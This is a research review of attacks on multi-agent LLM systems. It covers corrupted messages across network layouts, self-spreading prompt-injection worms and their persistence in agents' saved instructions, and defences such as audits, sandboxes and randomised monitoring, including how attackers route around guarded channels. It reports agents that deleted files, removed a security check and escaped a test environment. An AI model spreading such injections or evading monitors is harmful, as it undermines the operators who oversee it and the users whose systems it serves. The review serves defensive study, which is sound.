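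They then tried two repairs. The "Challenger" is an added instruction telling every agent to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. With a rewritten programmer, Self-collaboration solved 43.3% of the problems. The Challenger raised this to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4% and the two together to 75.0%, which recovered 96.4% of the 32.9 points lost. With errors inserted into messages, the two together raised the rate from 40.9% to 73.8%. Using both did not lower the score when no agent was faulty.

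Huang and colleagues tested these repairs only on programming tasks, and only in Self-collaboration and Camel. Code is unusually easy to check because any agent that can program can read it and find the mistake. In the refund system, an Inspector could not correct a false purchase date without its own access to the records. An Inspector that rewrites every message would also be a very valuable target for an attacker, and Huang and colleagues never tested a compromised one.

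### Do dense networks spread falsehoods or stop them?

In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, the chain was the most vulnerable layout and the mesh was the least vulnerable. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that networks with more connections are easier to mislead, which seems to contradict that result.

They gave six GPT-4o-mini agents a question that all of them could see. One agent defended a wrong answer, and the group exchanged answers and reasons for ten rounds. The researchers then measured how many of the five honest agents had the right answer, on average. The published version, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also includes runs without an attacker. Subtracting one set of results from the other gives the damage, in percentage points of accuracy:

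| Layout | Attacker's position | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ring | Any (all equivalent) | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Tree | Root | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "Star" | Centre | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Mesh | Any (all equivalent) | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The number of connections does not explain these results well. The mesh has the most links, yet it did better than the ring, the tree and the star on factual questions. It was also the safest of all on maths problems, though the differences were small. The centrality figures that Yu and colleagues report for the star match those of a wheel, in which the five outer agents are also linked in a ring, so it is not a pure star.

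The attacker's own position fits the factual results better. Yu and colleagues calculated the attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is higher when a node's neighbours also have high scores. It was 0.23 in the chain, 0.41 in both the ring and the mesh, 0.51 in the tree and 0.54 in the star. The damage on factual questions rises in the same order. The measure correlated negatively with the honest agents' accuracy (−0.9 on both the factual and the commonsense questions). Yu and colleagues considered the measure a failure for this reason, but we would expect a negative correlation if more central attackers do more damage.

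This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only five layouts, and another result in the published version counts against it. When Yu and colleagues moved the attacker from the centre of the star to the outside, the honest agents' final accuracy on the commonsense questions rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%. Moving it from the root of the tree to a branch raised accuracy by less than one point. Their star is a wheel, so an attacker on the outside still has three neighbours and can reach everyone else in two steps. This may be why the move mattered much less than in Abedini and colleagues' pure star, where a leaf could reach the other leaves only through the hub.

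The choice of model again made a large difference. With Claude 3 Haiku in place of GPT-4o-mini, the honest agents' final accuracy on factual questions was 29% in the chain and 9% in the star, both far worse than guessing.

*NetSafe* and *MESA* can both be right, because they measure different attacks on different tasks. In *NetSafe*, the attacker wants to change as many agents' answers as possible. A chain limits the damage because an attacker at one end is far from most of the other agents, who can answer the question without its help. In *MESA*'s customer-service tests, the attacker wants one wrong decision. Each agent in a chain needs facts from the previous agent's message and has no other source to check them against, whereas in a mesh the correct facts can still reach it by another route.

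The attackers also differ in strength. In *NetSafe*, adding links lets the attacker write to more agents, up to all five in the mesh. Li and colleagues' attacker always controls one channel, which is one of four in the chain but one of 20 in the mesh. None of these studies compared a chain with a mesh after compromising a whole agent that held unique records. That comparison would separate the effect of additional routes from the effect of additional sources.

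On maths problems, the attacker reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 4.9 points in every layout, much less than it usually did on factual questions. This is consistent with checking being important, because an agent can redo a calculation but can check a factual statement only against its own memory and the other agents' arguments.

### What an outsider can reach

The most damaging channel is of little use to an attacker who cannot get to it. Li and colleagues sorted the customer-service channels by what an attacker would need in order to corrupt the agent's messages:

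| Agent that sends the message | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent | The ability to write to the shop |
| Database agent | Permission to change records that users control |
| Policy agent | Permission to change the shop's curated rules or reference material |
| Supervisor, manager or transaction agent | Control of an internal agent, or a way to intercept its messages |

Attacks on channels from the internal agents often did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring. Attacks on channels from the customer-facing agent and the database agent, which are easier to reach, succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Counting links could not have revealed this difference, because every agent in a ring has one incoming and one outgoing channel. A likely reason for the difference is that internal agents pass on decisions as well as evidence. An attacker who changes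 "deny" to "approve" after the supervisor has decided does not have to persuade the supervisor.

False messages from the database agent succeeded more often than those from the customer-facing agent. Li and colleagues explain that the other agents treated database reports as facts but were more sceptical of what customers said. That scepticism doesn't protect the system if customers can edit records such as delivery dates or membership status, because the other agents will then treat a customer's claim as a fact.

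Exposure can change which channel poses the greater risk. As a rough calculation, suppose an outsider can always reach a channel where 18% of attacks succeed, and can sometimes reach an internal one where 70% succeed. The internal channel is the greater risk only if the outsider's chance of reaching it is above about one in four. If only 5% of attacks on the reachable channel succeed, that threshold falls to about one in 14. A defender who protects only the most critical channels could therefore leave the more likely attacks uncovered. Protecting only the exposed channels could also be a mistake, because an employee or a compromised supplier may already have internal access.

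The rates for reachable channels may not match what real outsiders could achieve. Li and colleagues completely rewrote the customer-facing agent's message, whereas a customer who lies can only influence what the agent writes. But they tested false information, not prompt injection, and prompt injection might let an outsider take over the agent's behaviour. A shop also handles many requests, so an attack that works one time in 20 may still be worth trying.

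An outsider may not need to mislead or compromise any agent. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied users who ask a system to do something harmful. A single GPT-4o agent with a web browser completed 10% of 100 such requests and refused 75% at the planning stage. When an orchestrator divided the same requests between two specialists, the system completed 38% and refused 40% at that stage. Specialists see individual steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form, which can look harmless without the rest of the request, so these agents, too, lack the information to check what they are told.

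Dividing the work was not always worse. With one general-purpose agent under the orchestrator, the system completed 5% of the harmful browser requests. In desktop tests, all the designs completed between 2% and 9%. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no design is safer in every setting and that the effects depend on both the model and the task. A design that limits the damage from a compromised agent may therefore do nothing against a malicious user.

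An attacker who can reach an agent may still not know which one to target. Kavathekar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows each agent's role and tools but not the internal details of its model. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the communication graph and the kinds of task the system handles. A defender can reasonably make these assumptions because secrecy is weak protection. Researchers have already partly inferred hidden communication graphs from agents' messages, as Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illusion*.

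## What have agent worms shown about where an attack starts?

In the refund example, an outsider can write to the customer-facing agent but not to the agents that approve and pay refunds. A self-replicating prompt injection, or agent worm, could still reach those agents, because each agent that accepts it also passes it on. The choice of starting agent might then matter less. Researchers have built several such worms since 2024 but have rarely tested how much the starting agent matters. In one experiment that tested this, a worm spread much less when the first infected agent could write to only one other agent.

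### From a false message to a worm

Each agent that a worm infects can infect others, so the worm can keep spreading without the agent where it started. A false purchase date, by contrast, does harm only once, because nobody has a reason to repeat it after the supervisor approves the refund.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker would need this ability to get deep into an organization of agents, because only a few agents deal with the outside world and the ones behind them may have more authority. In the terms used for the refund system, a worm could carry an attack from an exposed agent to a critical one.

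They also point out that attackers often don't need a worm, because compromising a single agent in current multi-agent systems usually gives them access to the machine that all the agents run on.

### When does an outbreak keep growing?

If the reproduction number is R, one infected agent leads to R new infections on average, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

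This gives 2 infected agents at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, counting the first. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can grow until it runs short of agents to infect. R depends on how many agents each infected agent meets, how often those agents accept the worm, and how long an agent stays infected, so the same worm can have a different R in different systems.

The starting agent matters in both cases, but in different ways. Suppose that every infected agent after the first meets five agents that the worm has not yet reached, while the first agent may have more contacts or fewer:

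| Agents the first one can write to | Average number infected if each attempt succeeds 10% of the time (R = 0.5) | Chance that the outbreak dies out if each attempt succeeds 40% of the time (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1% |

An outbreak that starts with an ordinary agent dies out only if each of that agent's five contacts either resists the worm (a 60% chance) or catches it (40%) and starts a branch that also dies out. If q is the chance that the outbreak dies out, then q = (0.6 + 0.4q)⁵, which gives the figure of about 11%.

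When R is below 1, a better-connected starting agent produces a larger but still limited outbreak. When R is above 1, the starting agent mainly affects whether the outbreak takes off. If it does, it grows through all the other agents, and its final size hardly depends on where it began.

An attacker can also try more than once. If it makes five separate starts, each from an agent with one contact, the chance that all five fail is 11%, the same as for one start from an ordinary agent. Similarly, Akbarpour and colleagues found that where a message spreads easily, a few extra starting points can make up for choosing them at random.

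This example assumes a large network in which infected agents keep meeting new ones. In a team of six, the worm soon runs out of agents to infect, so the first agent's own contacts account for a much larger share of the infections.

### Worms built from 2024 to 2026

The best-known early example is Morris II, which researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit presented in 2024. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, reports that they named it after the Morris worm that disrupted the internet in 1988 and tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. Schneier (2024), in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, relays the researchers' account of an infected email assistant that leaked data from its user's messages and spread the attack to another person's assistant.

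In the same year, Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith* reported that a single image could make a million agents ignore their safety rules, and Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* studied injections that pass from one agent to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues group both with Morris II as attacks in which the surrounding software stored and copied incoming material, so no agent had to decide to spread anything.

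Work from 2026 has mostly used agents that run for long periods and save their own notes. In *AgentWorm* (first titled *ClawWorm*), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active copies. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes.

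Papadopoulos and colleagues built two settings. In one, six coding agents work on a shared project. In the other, agents meet in pairs and afterward remember only what they saved to their files. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reported on a disclosure OpenAI made that September.

| Study | First agent infected | Did the starting point vary? | Furthest spread |
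|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One scripted agent | No | Five hops from agent to agent, the most the design allowed |
| Zha and Wang | An agent that read the attacker's message | No | Three agents in a row, including across frameworks |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | An agent that could only send messages | Yes, it could write to all five teammates or to only one | Much of the team when it could write to everyone |
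| Papadopoulos and colleagues, pairs | The first agent in a chain | No | Ten hops, the most they tried |
| OpenAI, as reported by Cross | The one agent in the simulation | No | One agent copied the injection, with no onward chain |

### How far the worms spread

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials in an isolated network, using five models. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another agent. They counted an infection as successful only if it survived a restart, carried out the attacker's test action and then spread again during routine use.

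By this measure, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The average success rate on the first attempt was 46%, so repeated attempts helped the attacker. An adapted version of the attack also succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a framework developed independently of OpenClaw.

The researchers also ran 90 chains to see how far the worm would travel without further help. Average chain length ranged from 3.0 to 4.8 hops, depending on how the worm travelled. Chains were shortest when agents had to write the message out themselves, because it became vaguer and less forceful with each retelling. The cascade models in influence maximization theory leave out this kind of change in the message. These runs used the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was also the easiest to infect.

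To estimate the reproduction number, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. Multiplying five by the success rates gives 2.0 new infections per cycle for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least resistant. They projected that, among 40,000 agents, 95% to 97% would be infected at any one time if operators cleaned up 5% of infections per cycle, and 37% to 58% if operators cleaned up half.

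These projections depend heavily on the figure of five contacts, which the researchers did not measure. At a 63% success rate, an agent that met only one other agent before its owner cleaned it up would infect 0.63 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. The researchers also expect the attack to spread more slowly in practice than in their tests, because busy channels dilute it and people may notice it.

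However, the success rate leaves out agents that spread the worm without carrying out the attacker's action. Kimi-K2.5 spread the worm in 55% of trials but had a 40% success rate. The projections also give every agent the same number of contacts, so they cannot show whether starting at a hub would help.

Zha and Wang's results are more relevant to an attacker with poor access. They started with a single message from an ordinary test account, and the worm infected three agents in a row without any human action. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions led an agent with many permissions to act for the attacker. An outsider attacking the refund system would need the same route, from the customer-facing agent to the transaction agent. However, the paper mostly reports whether each step worked, not how many attempts it took, so we cannot estimate a reproduction number from it.

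Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the chance of infection at each meeting. They tested four worms, which made agents do things ranging from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The first agent in a chain infected 61% of the agents it met, and later ones infected about 50%. At the later rate, an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two new agents.

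That setting favours a worm, because the agents were mostly idle and the researchers had refined the messages over many rounds to make them spread. Infection rates fell when agents had tasks to do, often because an infected agent worked on its task and didn't pass the worm on. Rates also fell when agents believed they were talking to strangers on a social network.

A worm can also keep spreading after it has lost its original purpose. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread ideologies as well as actions, and found that agents late in the chain often did not hold the original view. One message about AI rights lost its position on rights after several hops, but agents kept passing on the ritual that came with it.

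The starting point matters to an attacker who wants a particular outcome. A worm that starts with the customer-facing agent might lose the instruction to pay before it reaches the transaction agent. Starting closer to the target leaves fewer chances for the message to change.

### A first agent with five contacts or one

The coding team provides the most direct evidence on where to start. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one of the six agents an ideology and an urge to spread it. Two of the ideologies they tested were mostly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and of AI over people). They counted another agent as infected only if its saved notes clearly promoted the ideology at the end.

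In one layout, the first agent could write to all five teammates. In the other, it was a leaf that could write to only one teammate, which could write to the rest. Adoption was low in the second layout because the middle teammate usually did not pass the idea on.

The result fits the worked example, in which an outbreak that starts from an agent with one contact usually dies out. It also suggests that these worms were weak spreaders. Even when the first agent could reach everyone, it did much of the spreading itself. When later agents spread the worm little further, the attack behaves like a broadcast, and its reach depends mainly on how many agents the first one can contact.

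The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had refined the messages in the layout where the first agent could reach everyone, which favors direct persuasion over onward spread. Messages refined in the harder layout might have crossed the gap more often. The experiment also had no hub among less connected agents, so it shows that a very poor starting point can hold a worm back, but not how much a very good one would help.

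The model behind the first agent can matter as well as its position, because a well-placed agent is no use to an attacker if it refuses to spread the worm. When the researchers planted the action worms in an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent refused to spread them, deleted them from its own instructions and warned the agent it met.

More capable models are not always safer, though. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action worms as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet both resisted the AI supremacy ideology in the coding team, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted it. An attacker choosing a starting agent therefore also has to consider the action or belief the worm is meant to spread.

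When agents adopted harmful ideas, some abandoned their coding work and discussed how to convert or exclude teammates. Truly harmful actions were rare. In the AI supremacy runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents tried to alter settings on their host machine in only one of 20 trials.

### Saved notes keep agents infectious

An infected agent that keeps no memory between sessions can infect others only during the current session, but one that saves the worm in its notes or standing instructions can infect others until someone removes the worm. Suppose an infected agent meets two new agents per session and infects each with probability 0.2. If the infection lasts one session, the agent infects 0.4 others on average (R = 0.4), and the outbreak soon ends. If it lasts five sessions with the same probability of infection per meeting, R is 2.

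Zhang and colleagues restarted agents with saved worm infections five times in each of 90 trials, and the worm survived every restart. No agent removed it unprompted.

A worm also spreads more when agents save it in the instructions they load at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that 88% of infected agents did this, and these agents infected 55% of the agents they met next. Agents that saved the worm elsewhere infected only 17%, mainly because they overlooked it in the next session and did not try to spread it.

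Blocking the attacker's commands does not necessarily stop a worm from spreading. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands agents could run, the attacker's test action never succeeded, but 70% of agents still passed the worm on, compared with 76% without the restriction. A defender who looked only for harmful actions would miss these agents, which the researchers call asymptomatic carriers.

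Isolation worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues ran agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards changes at the end of each session, no infection lasted or spread. OpenClaw already includes this option, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could analyse had it switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical users.

Zha and Wang found that a worm could still spread when agents could send messages but not write files, which seems to contradict the sandbox result. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues tested for spread in a fresh conversation, after an unsaved infection would have disappeared. Before then, an agent without saved notes may still pass on a message it has just read.

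Zha and Wang therefore focus on cases where an agent saves outside material, rereads it later and then takes a risky action. Their defence blocks the rereading and limits what an agent may do after reading untrusted content. It stopped every attack they tried against one of the three frameworks.

Long-lasting infections also make an outbreak hard to end. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a worm has infected many agents, operators may have to reset most of them at the same time, because any that remain infected could reinfect the others. By that stage, cleaning only the first infected agent would achieve little.

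### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues also added a short warning to each new agent's standing instructions. It said that some messages are designed to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. With this warning, the action worms stopped spreading completely. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the worm from its instructions.

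A warning might fail against attacks designed to get around it, so the researchers reran their refinement process against agents that had the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts, they had not found a worm that could spread beyond one hop. One version spread one hop about 5% of the time.

The second test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the method tends to produce messages with explicit requests to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. A subtler worm, or one that first persuades the agent to ignore its instructions, might do better.

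Written warnings were much less effective in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The researchers tried three sets of security instructions drawn from advice published by OpenClaw users. Across four models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time without a warning, 55% with general advice to be careful, and 37% with the strictest instructions, which told agents not to change their own settings when outsiders asked. Each model had only five trials per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

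The two teams used different models, worms and warnings, and neither tested its warning against the other's worm. The more successful warning may have worked better because it described self-spreading messages directly, while the OpenClaw advice concerned untrusted content and changes to settings. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that once the attack had entered an agent's trusted instructions, the agent often gave it the same authority as the warning and followed whichever was more specific. A warning may therefore be more effective before an agent is infected than afterward.

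### Evidence from outside the laboratory

OpenAI's own testing system, GPT-Red, found the attacks that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that sends prompts to GPT models, observes how they respond and tries again. OpenAI also gave it the goal of making the target model repeat the injection where others could read it.

According to Cross, GPT-Red succeeded against research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a related test succeeded against GPT-5.5. In one simulation, the agent also deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security check from a software project. The published examples show that an agent can become a source by copying the injection, but none shows a second agent accepting it. They also don't estimate R or compare starting points.

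CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the disclosure, reports that OpenAI said it had seen no sign of these injections in real security incidents or anywhere outside training environments. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses in training, and expects future models to resist it better.

Cross also lists real security failures from 2026. In one, agents from an OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, but the incident did not involve an injection copying itself from one agent to another.

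Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for worms on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents. They started with about 1.4 million posts, removed a large spam campaign, and searched the remaining 700,000 for language about spreading a message or changing an agent's instructions. A language model then picked out about 2,000 posts, by roughly 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start something like a worm.

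None of these attempts had clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posted at matching intervals and produced most of the activity. Some other agents followed the instructions in the posts, but new posts stopped soon after the seven accounts went quiet. If each agent that joined in had recruited more than one other on average, activity should have continued without the seven accounts. This suggests that R was below 1 and that most of the spread came directly from the accounts that started it.

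A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. One account wrote most of the posts, but other agents took part more freely and continued for a while after that account slowed down. People had also heard about the religion elsewhere online, so human owners may have told some of these agents to join.

The researchers also had difficulty starting an outbreak on a private copy of the site. Agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message. Only a version that also used conventional malware spread moderately well, and only on Gemini 3 Flash. On a public site, an attacker may do better by posting the same thing many times, since any post can reach any agent without other agents passing it on.

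The Moltbook search covered public posts up to 18 March 2026 and relied on explicit language about spreading, so it could have missed subtler messages and anything agents passed on in private.

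## Which agents should a defender protect first?

An operator who cannot guard or clean every agent must choose which to protect first, as epidemiologists do when vaccine is scarce. For anything that spreads from node to node, network scientists recommend a well-studied strategy of starting with the nodes that have the most links, provided that some have far more than others. This strategy suits agent worms better than the refund example, where one false date from a poorly connected agent does the damage. Researchers have therefore also tested rankings designed for AI agents, but these protect much less once the attacker knows which agents are guarded.

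### Why a few hubs matter so much

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had about four links. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few very large hubs. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

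In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of nodes didn't change the average distance between nodes, because most nodes had few links and few paths ran through them. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that distance, and removing about 18% broke the network into disconnected pieces. On a real map of the Internet, removing the best-connected 3% or so was enough to break it up. In the even network, it hardly mattered whether the best-connected nodes were removed first or nodes were removed at random.

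These results also help a defender. A vaccinated hub stops carrying the infection but keeps doing its ordinary work, so protecting the same few nodes could interrupt the spread without disconnecting the network.

*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) calculates how much protection a network needs. In its model, infected nodes can infect their neighbours, recover and then catch the infection again. This resembles agents whose operators reset them without fixing the weakness that let the worm in. The spreading rate λ (lambda) is the rate at which an infection crosses a link, divided by the rate at which infected nodes recover. If a worm crosses a given link once every ten days on average, and an infected agent stays infected for one day, λ is 0.1.

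An infection dies out if λ is below a threshold and can persist if λ is above it. The threshold is

λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here k is a node's number of links, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k over all nodes, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. The square appears because a node with 20 links has ten times as many chances to catch the infection as a node with two, and then ten times as many chances to pass it on. This is a mean-field calculation, meaning it uses only the number of links each node has and ignores which nodes those links connect.

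Suppose a platform has 100 agents, of which 90 have two links each and 10 are hubs with 20 links each. The average number of links is (90 × 2 + 10 × 20)/100 = 3.8, and the average of the squared number of links is (90 × 4 + 10 × 400)/100 = 43.6. The threshold is therefore 3.8/43.6, or about 0.087. If the same links were spread evenly, the threshold would be about 0.26. The hubs therefore let an infection persist at about a third of the rate otherwise required.

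| Agents the defender protects | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.087 |
| Ten at random | 0.097 |
| The ten hubs | At least 0.5 |

Once the ten hubs are protected, each of the other 90 agents has at most two links that can carry an infection. The average squared number of links is then at most twice the average number of links, so the threshold is at least 0.5. Protecting agents at random only reduces the spreading rate by the share of agents protected. Against a worm with a λ of 0.25, a defender would need to protect about 65 agents chosen at random, whereas protecting the ten hubs would be more than enough.

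Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast in simulations with a λ of 0.25. In a network with large hubs, protecting the best-connected 16% of nodes ended the infection. In a large enough network of this kind, random protection had to cover nearly every node to do the same. In a network with evenly spread links, about 38% of nodes needed protection, and choosing the best-connected ones was no better than choosing at random. Counting links therefore doesn't help a defender decide which agents to protect in a ring or a mesh.

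The theory assumes that protection always works, but no one can guarantee that for a language model. If hardening only halved each hub's chance of catching the worm, the threshold in the example would rise to about 0.16, well below 0.5. Partially protecting the hubs still works better than completely protecting ten random agents, but it would not stop the worm with a λ of 0.25.

Curing hubs faster can also help. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a strategy that cures infected nodes at a rate proportional to their number of links. An operator could imitate this by clearing a hub's saved notes more often than a leaf's.

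### Protecting hubs without a complete map

To protect the hubs, a defender has to find them. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that doesn't require a map of the network. The defender picks nodes at random, then protects a random contact of each one. Like the named friends in the Honduran villages, these contacts tend to be well connected. In the example with 100 agents, a random agent is a hub 10% of the time, but a random contact is a hub about 53% of the time, because hubs hold 200 of the 380 link ends.

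Cohen and colleagues calculated that, in networks with a few very large hubs, this method stops an epidemic after protecting about 25% of nodes, while random protection requires nearly 100%. Protecting only nodes named by at least two others lowers the requirement further, but the method is still less efficient than protecting the hubs directly. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) later reduced this difference with another method that relies only on local information.

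Cohen and colleagues also expected their method to be harder to manipulate than one that asks people how many contacts they have. A compromised agent could understate its own links to avoid scrutiny, but it has less control over what its neighbours report.

The developer of a small system usually wrote the communication graph, so they don't need to guess it. The method is more useful on an open platform such as Moltbook, where agents choose their own contacts. But a developer's graph can also be wrong. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for channels between supposedly separate runs in 14 setups for testing AI agents in parallel. With the default settings of one popular tool, they passed three test messages between two supposedly separate environments over a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network closed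 the channel. A defender who didn't know about such a network would leave its hub off the list of agents to protect.

Attacks can also spread through the files agents share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reconstructed which agents read each other's files in 12 runs of such an attack. In 11 of the runs, agents whose files had more readers tended to become infected earlier, partly because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns. Once exposed, however, agents adopted the attacker's goal at a similar rate regardless of their position in the network.

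The first agent to read one contaminated file resisted it, but the file stayed in the workflow, and the three agents that read it later all adopted the goal. In immunization theory, an infection that reaches a protected node goes no further by that route. An agent that only ignores a bad file doesn't protect the agents that read it next, so a hardened hub should also remove or flag the file.

### Auditing the most central agents

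*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of protecting central nodes to language-model agents. It gives each agent an importance score:

S(i) = degree + betweenness + closeness

The system scales each term for the size of the network, then audits only the top 30% of agents, in two stages:

1. Three small models, drawn at random from a pool of auditors, each judge whether an output is safe to pass on. It goes through only if all three agree.
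2. If any of them objects, a panel of larger models examines the output and decides by majority vote.

When the panel finds an error, the system checks the agents that supplied the information, working backwards until it finds the source.

Wang and colleagues tested this on groups of six working agents, one of them malicious, with six auditors. Averaged over four sets of questions and five layouts, the attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, and the defence restored 19.8 of them, or 92.5% of the loss. On commonsense questions, they also compared auditing the central agents with auditing random ones or all of them:

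| Layout | No attack | Attack, no audit | Random agents audited | Central agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 91.8% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Chain | 91.5% | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Tree | 90.7% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Ring | 88.9% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Mesh | 90.9% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Auditing central agents recovered about 5 points more than random auditing in the star, about 3 more in the chain and the tree, and almost none in the ring and the mesh, as immunization theory would predict. Random auditing alone provided most of the benefit, recovering 17 of the 23 points lost in the star. This is probably because an audit of almost any agent can expose an error that came from elsewhere, and the backward search then finds its source.

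The defence added 13.9% to the running time when there was no attack, compared with 48.0% for a method in which agents vote on every answer. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of harmless outputs, and the panel reduced this to between 2% and 3%.

These results come from questions of fact, common sense and mathematics, which an auditor can answer for itself. In the refund system's star layout, the importance score ranks the supervisor first and the database agent equal with the other three leaves. An auditor reading the supervisor's decision would find it consistent with the reported date and, without access to the purchase record, would have no reason to look further.

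### Guarding the most damaging channels

The ranking in *MESA* is meant to capture this kind of dependence by combining the shape of the graph with test runs on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues used the ranking with a real detector in their customer-service system. The detector compared the claims in a message with what the receiver had learned from other sources. If they conflicted, it replaced the message with a neutral placeholder and let the remaining agents continue.

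| Channels monitored | Successful attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack | Detector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, highest ranked | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 20%, random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 40%, highest ranked | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| 40%, random | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top fifth of the channels prevented almost as many attacks as monitoring every channel, with less than a quarter of the checks. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on ten combinations of model and layout. The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 44% for the top-ranked channels and 0% to 29% for the random ones. The difference could still be real despite the overlap, because both policies ran on the same ten combinations, but its size is uncertain.

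The more serious limit is the detector. Even when it checked every message, it missed two thirds of the successful attacks, so better placement alone cannot help it catch more than a third. A likely reason is that the most damaging channels carry facts that the receiver cannot get anywhere else, so the detector has nothing to compare them with.

Guarding important channels also makes false alarms more harmful. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of legitimate messages under every policy, but losing a message on an important channel is more likely to spoil the decision. Ranked placement therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 4.1 points compared with random placement.

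Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. If every wrong decision costs the same, ranked placement beats random placement only when more than about 18% of tasks involve an attack that would otherwise succeed. If a successful fraud costs the shop 20 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about 1%.

A defender who knows which channels outsiders can reach can rank only those. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to one reachable channel per task and let the defender protect the highest-ranked of them, the attack success rate in the star network fell from 16.3% to 10.4%. It fell from 5% to 3% in the chain and stayed at 4% in the ring and the mesh.

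### When the attacker knows the plan

If a defender always protects the same channels, an attacker who learns which ones they are can target the others. Li and colleagues tested a defender who could protect two channels against an attacker who could corrupt three. One attacker knew the ranking but not which channels were protected, so it chose the top three, including both protected channels. Another knew which channels were protected and chose the next three in the ranking instead.

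The researchers also tried drawing the two protected channels at random before each run. The better-informed attacker then knew how the defender chose, but not the result of the draw. The table gives average attack success rates for the chain, the ring and the star, with two models:

| How the defender chose two channels | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
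| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Any two at random | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two at random from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| The top one, plus a random one from the next few | 10.0% to 12.8% | 55.3% to 59.4% |

Drawing from the top four was the best compromise. It cut the informed attacker's success by about 10 points and raised the less informed attacker's by less than 4. Nearly half of the attacks still succeeded, partly because this attacker is very strong for such small systems. In the chain, it can corrupt three of the four channels. With only six combinations of layout and model, differences of a point or two between the policies mean little.

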